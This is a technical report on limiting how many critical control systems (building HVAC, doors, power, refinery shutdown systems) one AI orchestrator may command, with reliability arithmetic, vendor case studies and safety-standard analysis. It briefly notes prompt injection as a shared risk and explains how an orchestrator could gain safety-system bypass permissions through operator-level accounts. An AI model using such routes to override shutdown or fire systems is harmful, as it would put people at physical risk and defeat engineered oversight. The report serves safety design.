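# Limiting how many critical systems one AI orchestrator may control

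## What an AI orchestrator is and what separate control means

Large installations use several control systems. A hospital, for example, has one for ventilation and another for electrical switchgear, and a ship has separate systems for propulsion, steering and ballast. These are all operational technology (OT), meaning computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. A domain is a set of equipment with its own control system and its own way of causing harm. An AI orchestrator is an AI system that coordinates several control systems and can send commands to at least one of them. Vendors already offer AI orchestrators for commercial buildings.

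Safety engineers have long kept certain controls separate so that one fault cannot disable both a process and its protection. For example, a chemical plant's safety-instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves for bringing the process to a safe state. Separate control in this sense means that no shared component can disable both systems. An AI orchestrator sits above the separate systems and may become a shared component that can disable more than one of them, which raises the question of how many domains one AI should command. That question is hard even to pose without first deciding what counts as commanding and what counts as one AI.

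### From the orchestrator to the valve

The basic unit of automatic control is the loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target value called the set point, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor changes the process accordingly. Loops can nest, with one supplying the set point for another, and their cycle times run from milliseconds to minutes.

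Engineers map the layers above the loop with the Purdue model, which ranks equipment and networks from level 0, the machinery, to level 5, the business. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The right-hand column adds an invented example of a water utility that lowers the pressure in one main overnight.

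| Purdue level | What sits there | In the water example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | The orchestrator |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including databases of past readings | The record of night-time demand |
| 2 | Local supervision: supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, operators' screens | The control server that sends out set points |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as programmable logic controllers (PLCs) | The PLC at the pumping station |
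| 0 | Sensors and actuators | The pressure gauge and the valve |

The orchestrator needs data in a usable form before it can act. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes one way to supply it. A software component translates the raw PLC signals into labelled events, and each agent subscribes to the events relevant to its role and responds with a command in a fixed format. In the water example, the command might be "main 12, set point 4 bar". The SCADA server checks that the sender's account may change that value, then passes the new set point to the PLC by radio or cable. The PLC runs a short program that repeatedly compares the gauge reading with the set point and moves the valve a little, until the pressure settles at 4 bar.

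A command to a breaker takes the same route, but the breaker opens or closes at once, so there is no gradual change in which someone might notice a mistake. A protective relay beside the breaker still offers some protection, since it can usually act on its own program without instructions from the control centre.

The orchestrator never moves the valve directly. It sends a set point to the programmable logic controller (PLC), which moves the valve. The PLC will act on a bad set point unless its own program or a system above it rejects the value. That system could be a command gateway, software outside the AI model that checks each command and can refuse it before it reaches equipment.

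The orchestrator also fits poorly into the table. CISA describes predictive models as typical of levels 0 to 3 and language models as typical of levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. It prefers designs that push data outwards and leave no standing route back in, but an orchestrator on the business network needs such a route to send set points down to level 2.

An AI can also control equipment by writing the program that runs it. In *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose an agent that writes and deploys this program, but they stress that fixed, deterministic logic still governs the actuators. In their small demonstration, the agent's program ran on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and three coloured lights stood in for a conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm. Keeping the deterministic logic is reasonable,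 because a language model is too slow and too variable to run a fast control loop. But a system that can rewrite the program has more power over a valve than one that can only change a set point, because it may also be able to rewrite the limits on acceptable set points.

### Four degrees of authority

Actuation authority is permission to change the physical state of equipment, and many industrial AI systems lack it. A read-only system takes in measurements and reports on them. CISA's example is a predictive-maintenance tool that has read-only access to plant data and estimates when a machine will need to come out of service.

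An advising system goes further and proposes actions, which a person then carries out through the ordinary controls. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, GridOptions, a tool in the control room of an electricity transmission operator. It shows operators the evidence for and against a range of options, because operators who can only accept or reject a single recommendation tend to rely on it too much or too little.

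A system that acts after approval prepares a command and sends it once a person agrees. On the operator's screen this can look almost identical to advising, but the software has an account with permission to write to the equipment, so a bug or an intruder that gets around the approval step can move a valve. A system that acts alone has the same permission and no approval step. Only these two kinds of system have actuation authority.

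CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before staff notice them. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. An AI that only reads data and gives advice can also cause harm, since a fabricated reading can lead a competent operator to do the wrong thing, but the operator has other instruments to check it against.

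A single installation can also move through these degrees over time. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) predicts that language-model agents will start as advisers, flagging unusual conditions and recommending remedies, before operators trust them with closed-loop control. A rule that sorted products by their description at purchase would miss that change, because what an orchestrator may command depends on the permissions its accounts currently hold.

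### Independence and the beta factor

Two systems are independent when the failure of one does not cause or accompany the failure of the other. The chance that both are down is then the chance that the first is down multiplied by the chance that the second is. A backup is valuable mostly because this product is smaller than either chance alone.

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail from one shared cause, so their failures are not independent. In their university teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the feature the systems share that exposes them all to the root cause. If a flood stops two pumps in the same basement, the flood is the root cause and the basement is the coupling factor. The coupling factors they list include the same hardware, software, procedures, maintenance staff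 and location.

Cascading failure is a separate mechanism, in which one system's failure causes another to fail. In NIST's example, a power grid loses the microwave link its control system uses. A large generator then goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout. An orchestrator can cause either kind of failure. It can send the same wrong command to two domains, or it can respond to a fault in one domain with a harmful action in another.

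The usual measure of common cause is the beta factor, β, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It is the fraction of a system's failures that also affect the other systems sharing the cause. Suppose two systems can each stop a tank from overflowing. Each fails silently about once in 50 years, and technicians test both every year and repair any faults they find. The failure rate λ is 0.02 a year and the test interval τ is one year. A system that fails silently stays down for half the interval on average, so at a random moment each is unavailable with probability λτ/2, or 1 in 100.

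For the pair, Rausand and Lundteigen give this approximation:

P(both down) ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

The left-hand term covers separate failures that happen to overlap. The 3 comes from averaging the square of a steadily growing probability over the interval. The right-hand term covers shared failures, which disable both systems at once and so behave like the failure of a single system.

| β | Separate failures that overlap | Shared failures | Chance that both are down |
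|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00013 | 0 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 5% | 0.00012 | 0.00050 | about 1 in 1,600 |
| 10% | 0.00011 | 0.00100 | about 1 in 900 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.01000 | 1 in 100 |

When β is 5%, one failure in twenty has a shared cause, but these shared failures make up about four fifths of the risk. When β is 100%, the second system adds no protection. A checklist in IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety equipment, gives β values of 0.5% to 5% for the logic and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves, though Rausand and Lundteigen find its scores somewhat arbitrary.

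Engineers wrote that checklist for hardware, so nobody should use it to estimate an orchestrator's β. The arithmetic still applies, though. Suppose one orchestrator can disable both overflow systems, and at a random moment there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has wrongly done so. That chance alone is more than seven times the chance that two independent systems are down together, even though the hardware is as separate as before.

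### What "one AI" can mean

Two domains can share an AI in at least four ways, and each is a coupling factor for different failures.

Two domains may share one running instance of an orchestrator, which is a single process with one memory. If it crashes, both domains lose it. If it receives a false reading, or an instruction an attacker has hidden in its data (a prompt injection), the error can affect its commands to both. This is also the kind of sharing most likely to turn a fault in one domain into an action in the other. CISA lists cascading failure from "tighter coupling of actions" among the risks of AI in operational technology (OT).

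Separate instances may still share one set of login credentials, in which case anyone who steals them can access every system they open. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, which lost communication with the grid operators, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team. The security firm IOActive (2026) points to CERT Polska's finding that reuse of credentials across such sites was common, so one compromised account could plausibly have unlocked all 30. The attack did not involve an AI orchestrator. CISA wants logs to show an AI's identity separately from those of people and machines. That helps investigators after an attack, but it does not reduce the number of domains the AI's identity can access.

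Domains may also have separate instances and passwords but use the same underlying model. They then share a tendency to make the same mistake in the same situation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the strongest version of this worry, that institutions using one model will make perfectly correlated errors. Measurements suggest that the correlation is imperfect. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and let groups of programs vote on the answer. Voting would have added no reliability if failures were perfectly correlated. Groups that drew all their programs from one model did gain some, but less than 0.3 of what they would have gained from independent failures.

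Mixing models had limited benefit. Across all their groups of three and five programs, Nogueira and colleagues found gains of only 0.43 and 0.44. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites such results to warn that counting providers may overstate a system's diversity.

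Shared errors may come partly from the instructions the models are given. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, used AI coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote programs from the same specification. On a million test inputs, two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures traced back to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification. Two orchestrators from different companies could likewise misread a badly written operating procedure in the same way. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. These studies show that errors correlate, but none measured how strongly they correlate in commands to pumps and breakers.

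Finally, different models may come from one supplier, in which case the main risk they share is becoming unavailable together. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company had to disable both for every customer to comply, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June. The dispute concerned cybersecurity, not industrial plant, but an orchestrator that relied on either model would have lost it in every domain on the same day, even if its owner had carefully separated the instances and passwords.

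### Two kinds of limit

A domain limit is a rule on how many domains one orchestrator may control. With a limit of one, the software that runs a building's heating could not also unlock its doors. An inspector can check such a rule by counting, without predicting how an accident would unfold. But the result depends on what counts as one orchestrator. Thirty orchestrators, each confined to its own site, would satisfy a limit of one even if a single password gave access to all of them.

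A consequence limit caps how much may be lost through any one failure, however many domains are involved. The unit might be megawatts of generation, hospital beds without power or people at risk. This limit can lead to the opposite decision from a limit on the number of domains. An orchestrator that controls an office's lights, blinds and plant watering commands three domains but can do little damage, while one that commands only the generators of a large region could black out a country. A consequence limit would restrict only the second. Its weakness is that someone has to estimate the loss beforehand, and cascading failures are hard to foresee.

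Neither rule says which systems must stay apart. Even two domains are too many if one exists to protect people from the other, but ten may be acceptable if they have little to do with one another. Aircraft makers even run many functions on one computer, relying on partitioning, which stops programs from taking each other's memory or processor time. The question for buildings, process plants, aircraft, ships, power grids and hospitals is whether capping the number of domains would prevent the failures that their engineers separated controls to avoid, or whether it would be better to cap consequences or ban joining particular systems.

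## Buildings: AI agents across heating, security and power

A large office building usually has a building management system (BMS), which runs the heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). Door access, electrical power and fire alarms normally have their own controllers, often from different manufacturers. Many of these systems can already exchange data over BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment. In a conventional link, an engineer writes the rule in advance, for example that a fire alarm stops certain fans. An AI agent instead infers what is happening from the data and chooses an action, which may be one that no engineer anticipated.

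### Forge Cognition at Nvidia's headquarters

Honeywell Technologies, which makes controls for buildings and factories, launched Forge Cognition in October 2026. The platform adds AI agents and digital twins (software models kept up to date with live data) to the systems that heat, cool, secure and power a building. It has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. Honeywell says in its launch announcement that the agents can "autonomously coordinate actions across existing systems". However, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company has not yet made the autonomous mode available. Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, expects people to stay in the loop for another two to three years, after which each customer will decide when to switch.

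The main trial is at Voyager, Nvidia's headquarters building in California, which covers about 750,000 square feet (70,000 square metres). The two companies agreed on five performance targets, measured the building's initial performance, and tracked progress weekly across about 900 pieces of equipment. In Control Global's *Honeywell's AI tools ease the move from automation to autonomy*, a Honeywell speaker said the company had connected 100,000 assets for Nvidia. That much larger figure may count every sensor and valve separately, or include other buildings.

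The first target was alarms. Venkatarayalu said that 90% to 95% of the alarms in Voyager's security and access system were false, and that Nvidia had eight or nine people on each shift clearing them. Honeywell used its own engineering knowledge to train Nemotron, Nvidia's open-source language model, to separate real alarms from noise. Honeywell reports up to 90% fewer unnecessary alerts, but that figure is for the building management system, not the security and access system.

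The figure also doesn't count real alerts that the software wrongly dismisses, which is the more dangerous mistake. Suppose a building produces 1,000 alerts, of which 950 are unnecessary, and the software removes 90% of the unnecessary ones. If it also dismissed five of the 50 real alerts, the reported reduction would still be 90%. Operators at Voyager can open each alarm that the model has classified and mark whether they agree, which could reveal missed alarms if they also check the ones the model dismissed.

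The second target was energy. The agents broke down electricity and heating costs by floor, zone and time of day. They found that heating in some zones followed a fixed setting of about 58°F (14°C) all year and did not respond when it was warmer outside. Honeywell says it has identified savings of close to 10%, but Lichtenberg notes that the building has not achieved them yet.

Neither result tests whether the agents can command equipment safely. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) lists three uses for Forge Cognition: sorting alarms, spotting HVAC equipment that is about to fail, and simulating changes that might save energy. All three give information to an operator. Honeywell is piloting the platform at a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore, Vanderbilt University and two of its own campuses, and could offer it at the more than 300,000 sites that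 have Honeywell equipment.

Honeywell advertises that each new connection to its Forge software makes the platform smarter for every customer. If lessons from one building change how agents behave in others, a wrong lesson could spread too. Limiting each building's orchestrator to one domain would not prevent this.

### Honeywell's reasons for keeping people in charge

Venkatarayalu's main reason is accuracy. Customers "really demand 99.9999%", he told a conference in October, while leading AI models "could be at 85%" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'*). Taken literally, these figures mean that customers want no more than one error in a million decisions, while the models would make 150,000. They were round numbers, and he did not tie them to a particular task, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would choose a wrong set point. But they suggest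 Honeywell thinks a slightly better model would not close the gap.

He also pointed out that buildings are safety-critical and cannot go out of service for an hour and a half to install new software, as a car can. Honeywell therefore plans to involve an operator when it sends updates to commercial buildings.

Venkatarayalu also said he would not deploy the agents without Honeywell's control system. Honeywell sells that system, so it has a commercial reason to say this, but the engineering reason is also sound. If the agents stop working, the ordinary controllers can keep each room at its last set point. The controllers offer less protection against an agent that keeps running but makes mistakes.

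In *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, says that hospitals, data centres and refineries run themselves perhaps 95% of the time and leave the exceptions to people, who can no longer keep up with the complexity. Kapur uses this as a sales argument for adding AI, but the same problem weakens human approval, because an operator who cannot keep up with the building may not be able to tell whether an agent's proposal is good. The agent can help by showing its evidence, but the operator then depends on the agent for the information needed to check it.

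For now, Honeywell's products leave decisions with the operator. In November 2026 it introduced EBI One, a command platform that uses Forge Cognition to assess a building's performance and inform the operator's actions, according to Eco News' *Honeywell Technologies unveils new EBI, fire and life safety and security innovations* (2026). The company is adding AI to its security software through a different product, due in 2027, and sells its new fire detectors separately from both. Its hotel platform, by contrast, combines security, fire safety, energy management and guest room access, according to Climate Control News' *Connected hospitality platform* (2026).

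### Willow's agents and the Dallas Fort Worth airport

Willow, a company that makes digital twins of buildings, launched two kinds of AI agent in September 2026. Workflow Agents filter alarms, look for root causes and assign maintenance jobs. Control Agents adjust the equipment itself, for example to match a schedule or the number of people present. The limits a customer sets determine whether a Control Agent must ask for approval or may act on its own, according to Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026).

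*Willow Solutions for the Public Sector*, a product page from the reseller Carahsoft, lists commands to adjust set points, close valves, move electricity use to off-peak hours, and charge and discharge batteries. One Willow installation could therefore control heating, water and power if its owner allowed it.

Willow's safeguards include approval thresholds, human override, a record of every action and the ability to roll back changes. Rollback works well when someone quickly notices a changed set point, but it cannot undo what happened in the meantime, such as a laboratory freezer warming up after the agent cut its power.

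Dallas Fort Worth International Airport, Willow's best-known customer, has connected more than 171,000 assets and "five building systems" to Willow's platform. Willow's *Dallas Fort Worth International Airport* (2025) identifies these as five separate building management systems, all doing broadly the same job. An inspector enforcing a domain limit would have to decide whether to count them as five domains, because each has its own controls, or as one, because all of them can cause the same kind of harm.

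The data that Willow collects there includes readings from the drinking-water control system, more than 800 water meters, sensors on the bridges that passengers use to board aircraft, lighting, windows that change their tint, lifts, escalators and moving walkways. The software runs about 301,000 automated checks on more than 124,000 live data points to find waste and early signs of failure.

The documented result of these checks is maintenance work. When the software finds a fault, staff assess it and plan the repair, and a technician receives the job on a mobile device. According to Willow's account of the airport's maintenance process, the software creates the work order automatically for some faults. *Implementing a GIS Powered Digital Twin at Dallas Fort Worth*, by Schwinghammer, Edwards and Shotz, set out an early roadmap that called for two-way links with the work-order systems, which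 would let the platform write to a maintenance database.

Climate Control News reports that Dallas Fort Worth airport saved nearly $4 million in a year by resolving the faults Willow found, postponing equipment replacement and reducing unplanned maintenance. None of this requires an agent to control equipment. The airport is good evidence that one AI system can usefully read data from many domains, but it has not shown that one can safely control them.

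### Agents with a narrower job

Some competitors give their software much less authority. R-Zero's mostly recommends repairs and changes to settings, though it can also adjust ventilation automatically based on how many people are using a space. Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026) reports R-Zero's claim that the software cut HVAC energy use in the administrative areas of hospitals by about 30% within 60 days. The monitored zones were empty enough to go into standby about two-thirds of the time, so busier buildings may save less. Because the software controlled only HVAC, the result weakens the case that large energy savings depend on giving one AI control of doors and power as well.

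Another design replaces the language model with a physics-based model of the building. PassiveLogic (2026) says its autonomous controls use such a model to make deterministic decisions, meaning the same inputs always produce the same output. This makes the software easier to test than a language model whose answers vary. It does not protect against wrong inputs, and a deterministic controller will respond to a broken sensor in the same wrong way every time.

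Intel has built AI agents for its own facilities. The agents recognise routine patterns and make forecasts, while people remain responsible for judgment and safety. Intel's *From Automation to Autonomy* presents it as an advantage that staff can clone each agent for use at other sites with minimal retraining. Cloning saves work, but it is also a coupling factor because every copy starts with the same flaws.

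### What fire codes keep separate

Among building systems, fire protection has the most developed rules on separation. The main document in the United States is NFPA 72, the National Fire Alarm and Signaling Code, whose latest edition is from 2025. It has legal force only where a state or city adopts it, and many still enforce an earlier edition.

NFPA 72 allows a fire alarm to share equipment and wiring with other building systems, provided those systems do not interfere with the alarm's required operation. A short circuit in the other equipment, or removing it for repair, must not block an alarm signal. Fire signals also take priority over other signals, even those that started first.

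UL 864 is the product standard that laboratories use to test fire alarm control units and their accessories. It has a category for smoke-control equipment, which runs fans and dampers (movable plates inside air ducts) to keep smoke out of escape routes. Many buildings use their ordinary ventilation fans for this, so the controllers that operate those fans in a fire need to have passed the UL 864 tests, even if they are used almost all year to keep offices comfortable. Smoke-control commands override comfort and energy-saving settings, and firefighters can override the automatic commands from their own panel.

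Similarly, US building codes require many kinds of electrically locked exit door to unlock when the fire alarm sounds or the lock loses power. The access system may control who comes in, but it should not be able to trap people during a fire.

None of these rules limits how many domains one controller may handle. One controller may handle both comfort and smoke control if it passes the tests, and the fire alarm may command fans and doors that belong to other systems. The rules restrict other systems' influence over the fire alarm. An orchestrator could read from the alarm without breaking the principle, but it should not be able to silence the alarm or overrule its commands. Lichtenberg reports that Honeywell's method starts by cataloguing a building's equipment, including fire control, after which AI agents learn how the systems relate and "run them". Whether this follows the principle depends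 on whether the agents can only read from the fire alarm or can also write to it.

Manufacturers can also combine fire safety functions in one system. Honeywell has built smoke control into its NOTIFIER INSPIRE fire alarm platform, which reduces the hardware a building needs, according to Firehouse's *Honeywell Unveils Advanced Smoke Control, Connected Life Safety Innovations* (2026). This integration makes it easier to keep an energy-saving agent away from smoke control, but it also means the alarm and smoke control share more equipment.

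The codes offer less protection against harm that builds up before a fire. Suppose a ventilation fan that also clears smoke has a worn belt, and the building management system raises an alert. If an alarm-sorting agent dismisses the alert as a nuisance, the fan may fail in a fire, even though the smoke-control command would have priority. Periodic tests should catch the fault eventually, but until then the agent would have weakened the building's fire protection without having any authority over fire equipment.

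### One wrong inference in three domains

In this hypothetical example, one orchestrator controls ventilation, door access and power in an office tower. Fifty people come to work on the twelfth floor during a public holiday, but the software that counts people from ceiling sensors froze overnight and still reports zero. The orchestrator concludes that the floor is empty and sends a command to each of the three systems.

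| Domain | Command | Direct effect | Evidence of people that the command removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | Put the floor on standby | The air slowly becomes stuffy | Carbon dioxide readings in the exhaust duct, where little air now passes the sensor |
| Door access | Apply the holiday lock schedule | People can leave but cannot get back in | New badge entries |
| Power | Switch off lights and sockets | Screens go dark and equipment stops | Electricity use |

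If the mistake affected only ventilation, its effects would be slow and fairly mild. A person doing office work breathes out about 18 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. On a floor that holds 4,500 cubic metres of air, fifty people would raise the concentration by about 200 parts per million an hour if no fresh air came in. They would have hours to report the problem before the air became worse than unpleasant. The same command could be far more serious in a hospital isolation room, where ventilation helps to contain infection.

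Adding control of doors and power speeds up the effects of the mistake and makes it harder to detect. If the systems were separate, people would keep using their badges and computers, and the badge and electricity records would contradict the sensor that reports an empty floor. But the orchestrator has locked the doors and cut the power, so when it checks again an hour later, it finds no new badge entries and almost no electricity use. Its own commands caused both, yet they appear to confirm that nobody is there.

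The connection between systems could also have prevented the problem. An orchestrator that compared the three sources before acting would have found that fifty people had badged in that morning, and might have concluded that the sensor had failed. It would need to read data from several systems to do this, but it would not need permission to control the doors.

Some benefits require commands in more than one domain. An orchestrator might cool a building early in the afternoon and then draw on a battery when electricity becomes expensive. A limit of one domain would rule this out. A rule could instead let the orchestrator control both ventilation and power but give it only read access to doors and fire alarms. This rule would also have kept the twelfth floor unlocked. A command gateway could also block commands to switch off power to a floor where people had badged in and not left.

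If a fire then started on the twelfth floor, properly separated fire systems would limit the damage from the orchestrator's mistake. The fire alarm would use its own detectors, release the exit doors and take over the smoke-control fans, whatever the orchestrator had recorded about the floor. But the mistake could still mislead the firefighters. According to Eco News, Honeywell's new Incident Command software shows emergency crews live data on conditions inside a building. If such a display took its headcount from the frozen sensor software, a crew might search the twelfth floor last. Restricting the orchestrator's commands would not prevent that, so the crew would need a headcount from another source, such as the morning's badge records.

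## Process plants: the separate shutdown system

Refineries and chemical plants follow the same principle as the fire codes, and they quantify it. An ordinary control system keeps flows, temperatures and pressures near their targets. A separate safety instrumented system (SIS) monitors a few critical measurements and stops the process if one passes a fixed limit.

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set the rules. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety equipment in any industry and is mainly for the companies that make it. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants and is mainly for the companies that design and run them.

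### From the flow sensor to the fuel valve

A fired heater burns gas to heat a liquid pumped through metal tubes. The liquid carries the heat away, so if the pump stops while the burner stays on, the tubes can overheat and burst. Ed Marszal, who has worked since 1994 on the US committee for process safety systems, uses this example in a 2025 podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. If the tubes hold water, a burst may only damage the heater. In some refinery units, the tubes hold hydrogen, hydrocarbons and toxic hydrogen sulphide at more than 1,000 psi (about 70 bar), and a burst could kill people.

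The SIS prevents this by cutting off the fuel. A sensor measures the flow through the tubes, and a logic solver (a computer built for safety work) compares the reading with a minimum. If the flow is too low, the logic solver removes the signal that holds the fuel valve open. In a common design, a spring then closes the valve, so the heater also shuts down if the SIS loses power.

Restarting the heater takes time because operators must clear any unburned gas from the firebox before they relight the burner. The interruption can also spoil the product or force them to restart other equipment. Some plants therefore delay the SIS's shutdown and let the ordinary control system turn the burner down to a minimum flame, too weak to damage the tubes, until someone starts the spare pump. They can wait because the tubes usually take at least several minutes to fail.

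Engineers call each of these defences a protection layer. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017) shows the usual order in which they act as a measurement rises. An operator first responds to an alarm, the SIS then shuts the process down if the measurement keeps rising, and a mechanical device acts last.

Safety logic solvers often contain several processors that do the same calculation and compare their results. An ordinary control system more often has a backup controller on standby, which takes over when the main controller detects its own fault. If the main controller does not detect the fault, the backup does not take over. IEC 61511 therefore does not treat a standby controller as independent. A standby copy of an orchestrator would have the same weakness.

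### Safety integrity levels

An SIS usually has many safety functions, such as closing the fuel valve when the flow is low. Engineers assign each function a safety integrity level (SIL) according to how much it must reduce the risk. The table uses the ranges published by PR electronics, which makes signal equipment for these systems, and also shows the hourly rates converted to years.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in frequent or constant use | Equivalent to one failure in |
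|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the chance of failing when needed is the measure for functions that have to act no more than about once a year. The heater's low-flow shutdown is normally one of these. Functions that act more often must meet the hourly failure rates.

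A function that reduces risk by a factor of ten or less falls below SIL 1, and most of IEC 61511 does not apply to it. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* still tells inspectors to expect such a function to be independent of ordinary control wherever reasonably practicable.

These probabilities depend on maintenance. Marszal describes a refinery whose consultants had assumed that staff would test certain shutdown valves every six months, although the plant stopped only once every four years. A single valve tested one-eighth as often is about eight times as likely to be broken when the plant needs it. This refinery had installed its valves in pairs, and a new calculation showed that a four-year interval was good enough. Without the second valves, the system might have missed its target despite the consultants' calculations.

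### How a shared failure changes the accident rate

Engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate how often an accident will happen. They multiply how often the event that would start it occurs by the chance that each protection layer fails.

The usual starting figure for control failures is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. It comes from clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511, which forbids engineers to assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about one failure every 11 years, for an ordinary control system. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal calls the figure pessimistic, because at that rate a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten such failures a year. He accepts it partly because plants manage ordinary controls loosely, and staff can often switch a loop to manual without formal approval.

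Suppose the heater's flow control fails 0.1 times a year and its shutdown system fails 1 time in 100 when needed, which is the best performance within SIL 1. If the two are independent, the accident rate is:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one accident in 1,000 years

Now suppose that 10% of the control failures also disable the shutdown system. Those failures cause 0.01 accidents a year by themselves. The other 90% still face a working shutdown system, which fails 1 time in 100:

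(0.1 × 0.1) + (0.09 × 0.01) = 0.0109 a year, or one accident in about 92 years

The accident rate is about eleven times higher, although both systems fail as often as before. Even a small overlap makes a difference:

| Control failures that also disable the shutdown system | Accidents a year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0010 | 1,000 years |
| 0.1% | 0.0011 | about 910 years |
| 1% | 0.0020 | about 500 years |
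| 10% | 0.0109 | about 92 years |
| All | 0.1000 | 10 years |

This percentage resembles the beta factor, but it applies to a failure and the protection against it rather than to two backups. A better shutdown system does little to offset the overlap. With a 10% overlap, a shutdown system that failed only 1 time in 1,000 would cut the accident rate from 0.0109 to 0.0101 a year.

Separation keeps the SIS working, but an orchestrator could also raise the accident rate without touching the SIS, by making the plant need it more often. If the orchestrator saved energy by running the heater closer to its limits, and dangerous drops in flow became twice as common, accidents would double to 0.002 a year. HSE says designers of safety systems should allow for control failures that make those systems act more often.

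### What the separation rule allows

The main separation requirement is clause 11.2.4 of IEC 61511. Unless the ordinary control system itself meets the standard, the SIS must be separate and independent from it "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised". Marszal, in a later Kenexis episode, calls that qualification backpedalling. The two systems may exchange operating information, and may share a sensor or valve if engineers can show that a control system failure would not stop the SIS from working. HSE's guidance is similarly flexible, and says protective systems should be "sufficiently independent" of control.

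The standard is stricter about a shared device whose failure could both start an accident and disable the protection against it. Suppose the heater had only one flow sensor and it stuck at a normal reading. If the real flow fell, the control system would not correct it, and the SIS would not close the fuel valve. Clause 11.2.10 prohibits this kind of sharing unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Installing a second sensor may not be enough, because the same dirty liquid can clog both.

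Most data flows from the SIS to the control system, so operators can see what the SIS is doing. Marszal says two kinds of command routinely go the other way. Resets allow the process to restart after a shutdown, and bypasses switch off a safety function, for example while technicians repair a valve. A bypass that someone forgets to remove leaves the plant without that protection.

Bypass permissions are probably the easiest way for an orchestrator to gain authority over the SIS by accident. If its account has the same permissions as an operator's, and operators can apply bypasses from their screens, the orchestrator can apply them too. The standard requires plants to confirm that information sent to the SIS is correct and does not compromise safety. *BPCS Requirements*, a collection of clauses on Scribd, describes one method, which is to let the control system write only to specific values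 in the SIS.

A plant could instead build its ordinary control system to the full safety standard and combine it with the shutdown system. Marszal sees almost no reason to do this, because every change of set point would need formal approval. An orchestrator that adjusts set points all day would be of little use under that rule.

Putting an AI model inside the SIS would be harder still, because any software there that could interfere with a safety function must meet that function's integrity level. Honeywell's technology chief suggested that leading AI models are 85% accurate. Taken literally, that would mean 15 failures in 100, which is too many even for SIL 1.

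### The limit on credit for the control system

Engineers often want to count protection that the ordinary control system provides, such as the minimum flame, in their risk analysis. IEC 61511 limits how much of it they may count. This may be the closest existing precedent for a domain limit, although a domain limit would count the critical systems that one orchestrator controls.

It counts protection layers that depend on the ordinary control system, within a single accident sequence, and only those that the risk analysis relies on. Clause 9.3.2 allows each of them to reduce the estimated risk by a factor of ten at most. Clause 9.3.4 then sets the maximum number:

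| What starts the accident sequence | Layers the analysis may credit to the control system | Largest total reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| A failure of the ordinary control system | One | 10 times |
| Anything else, such as a broken pump | Two | 100 times |

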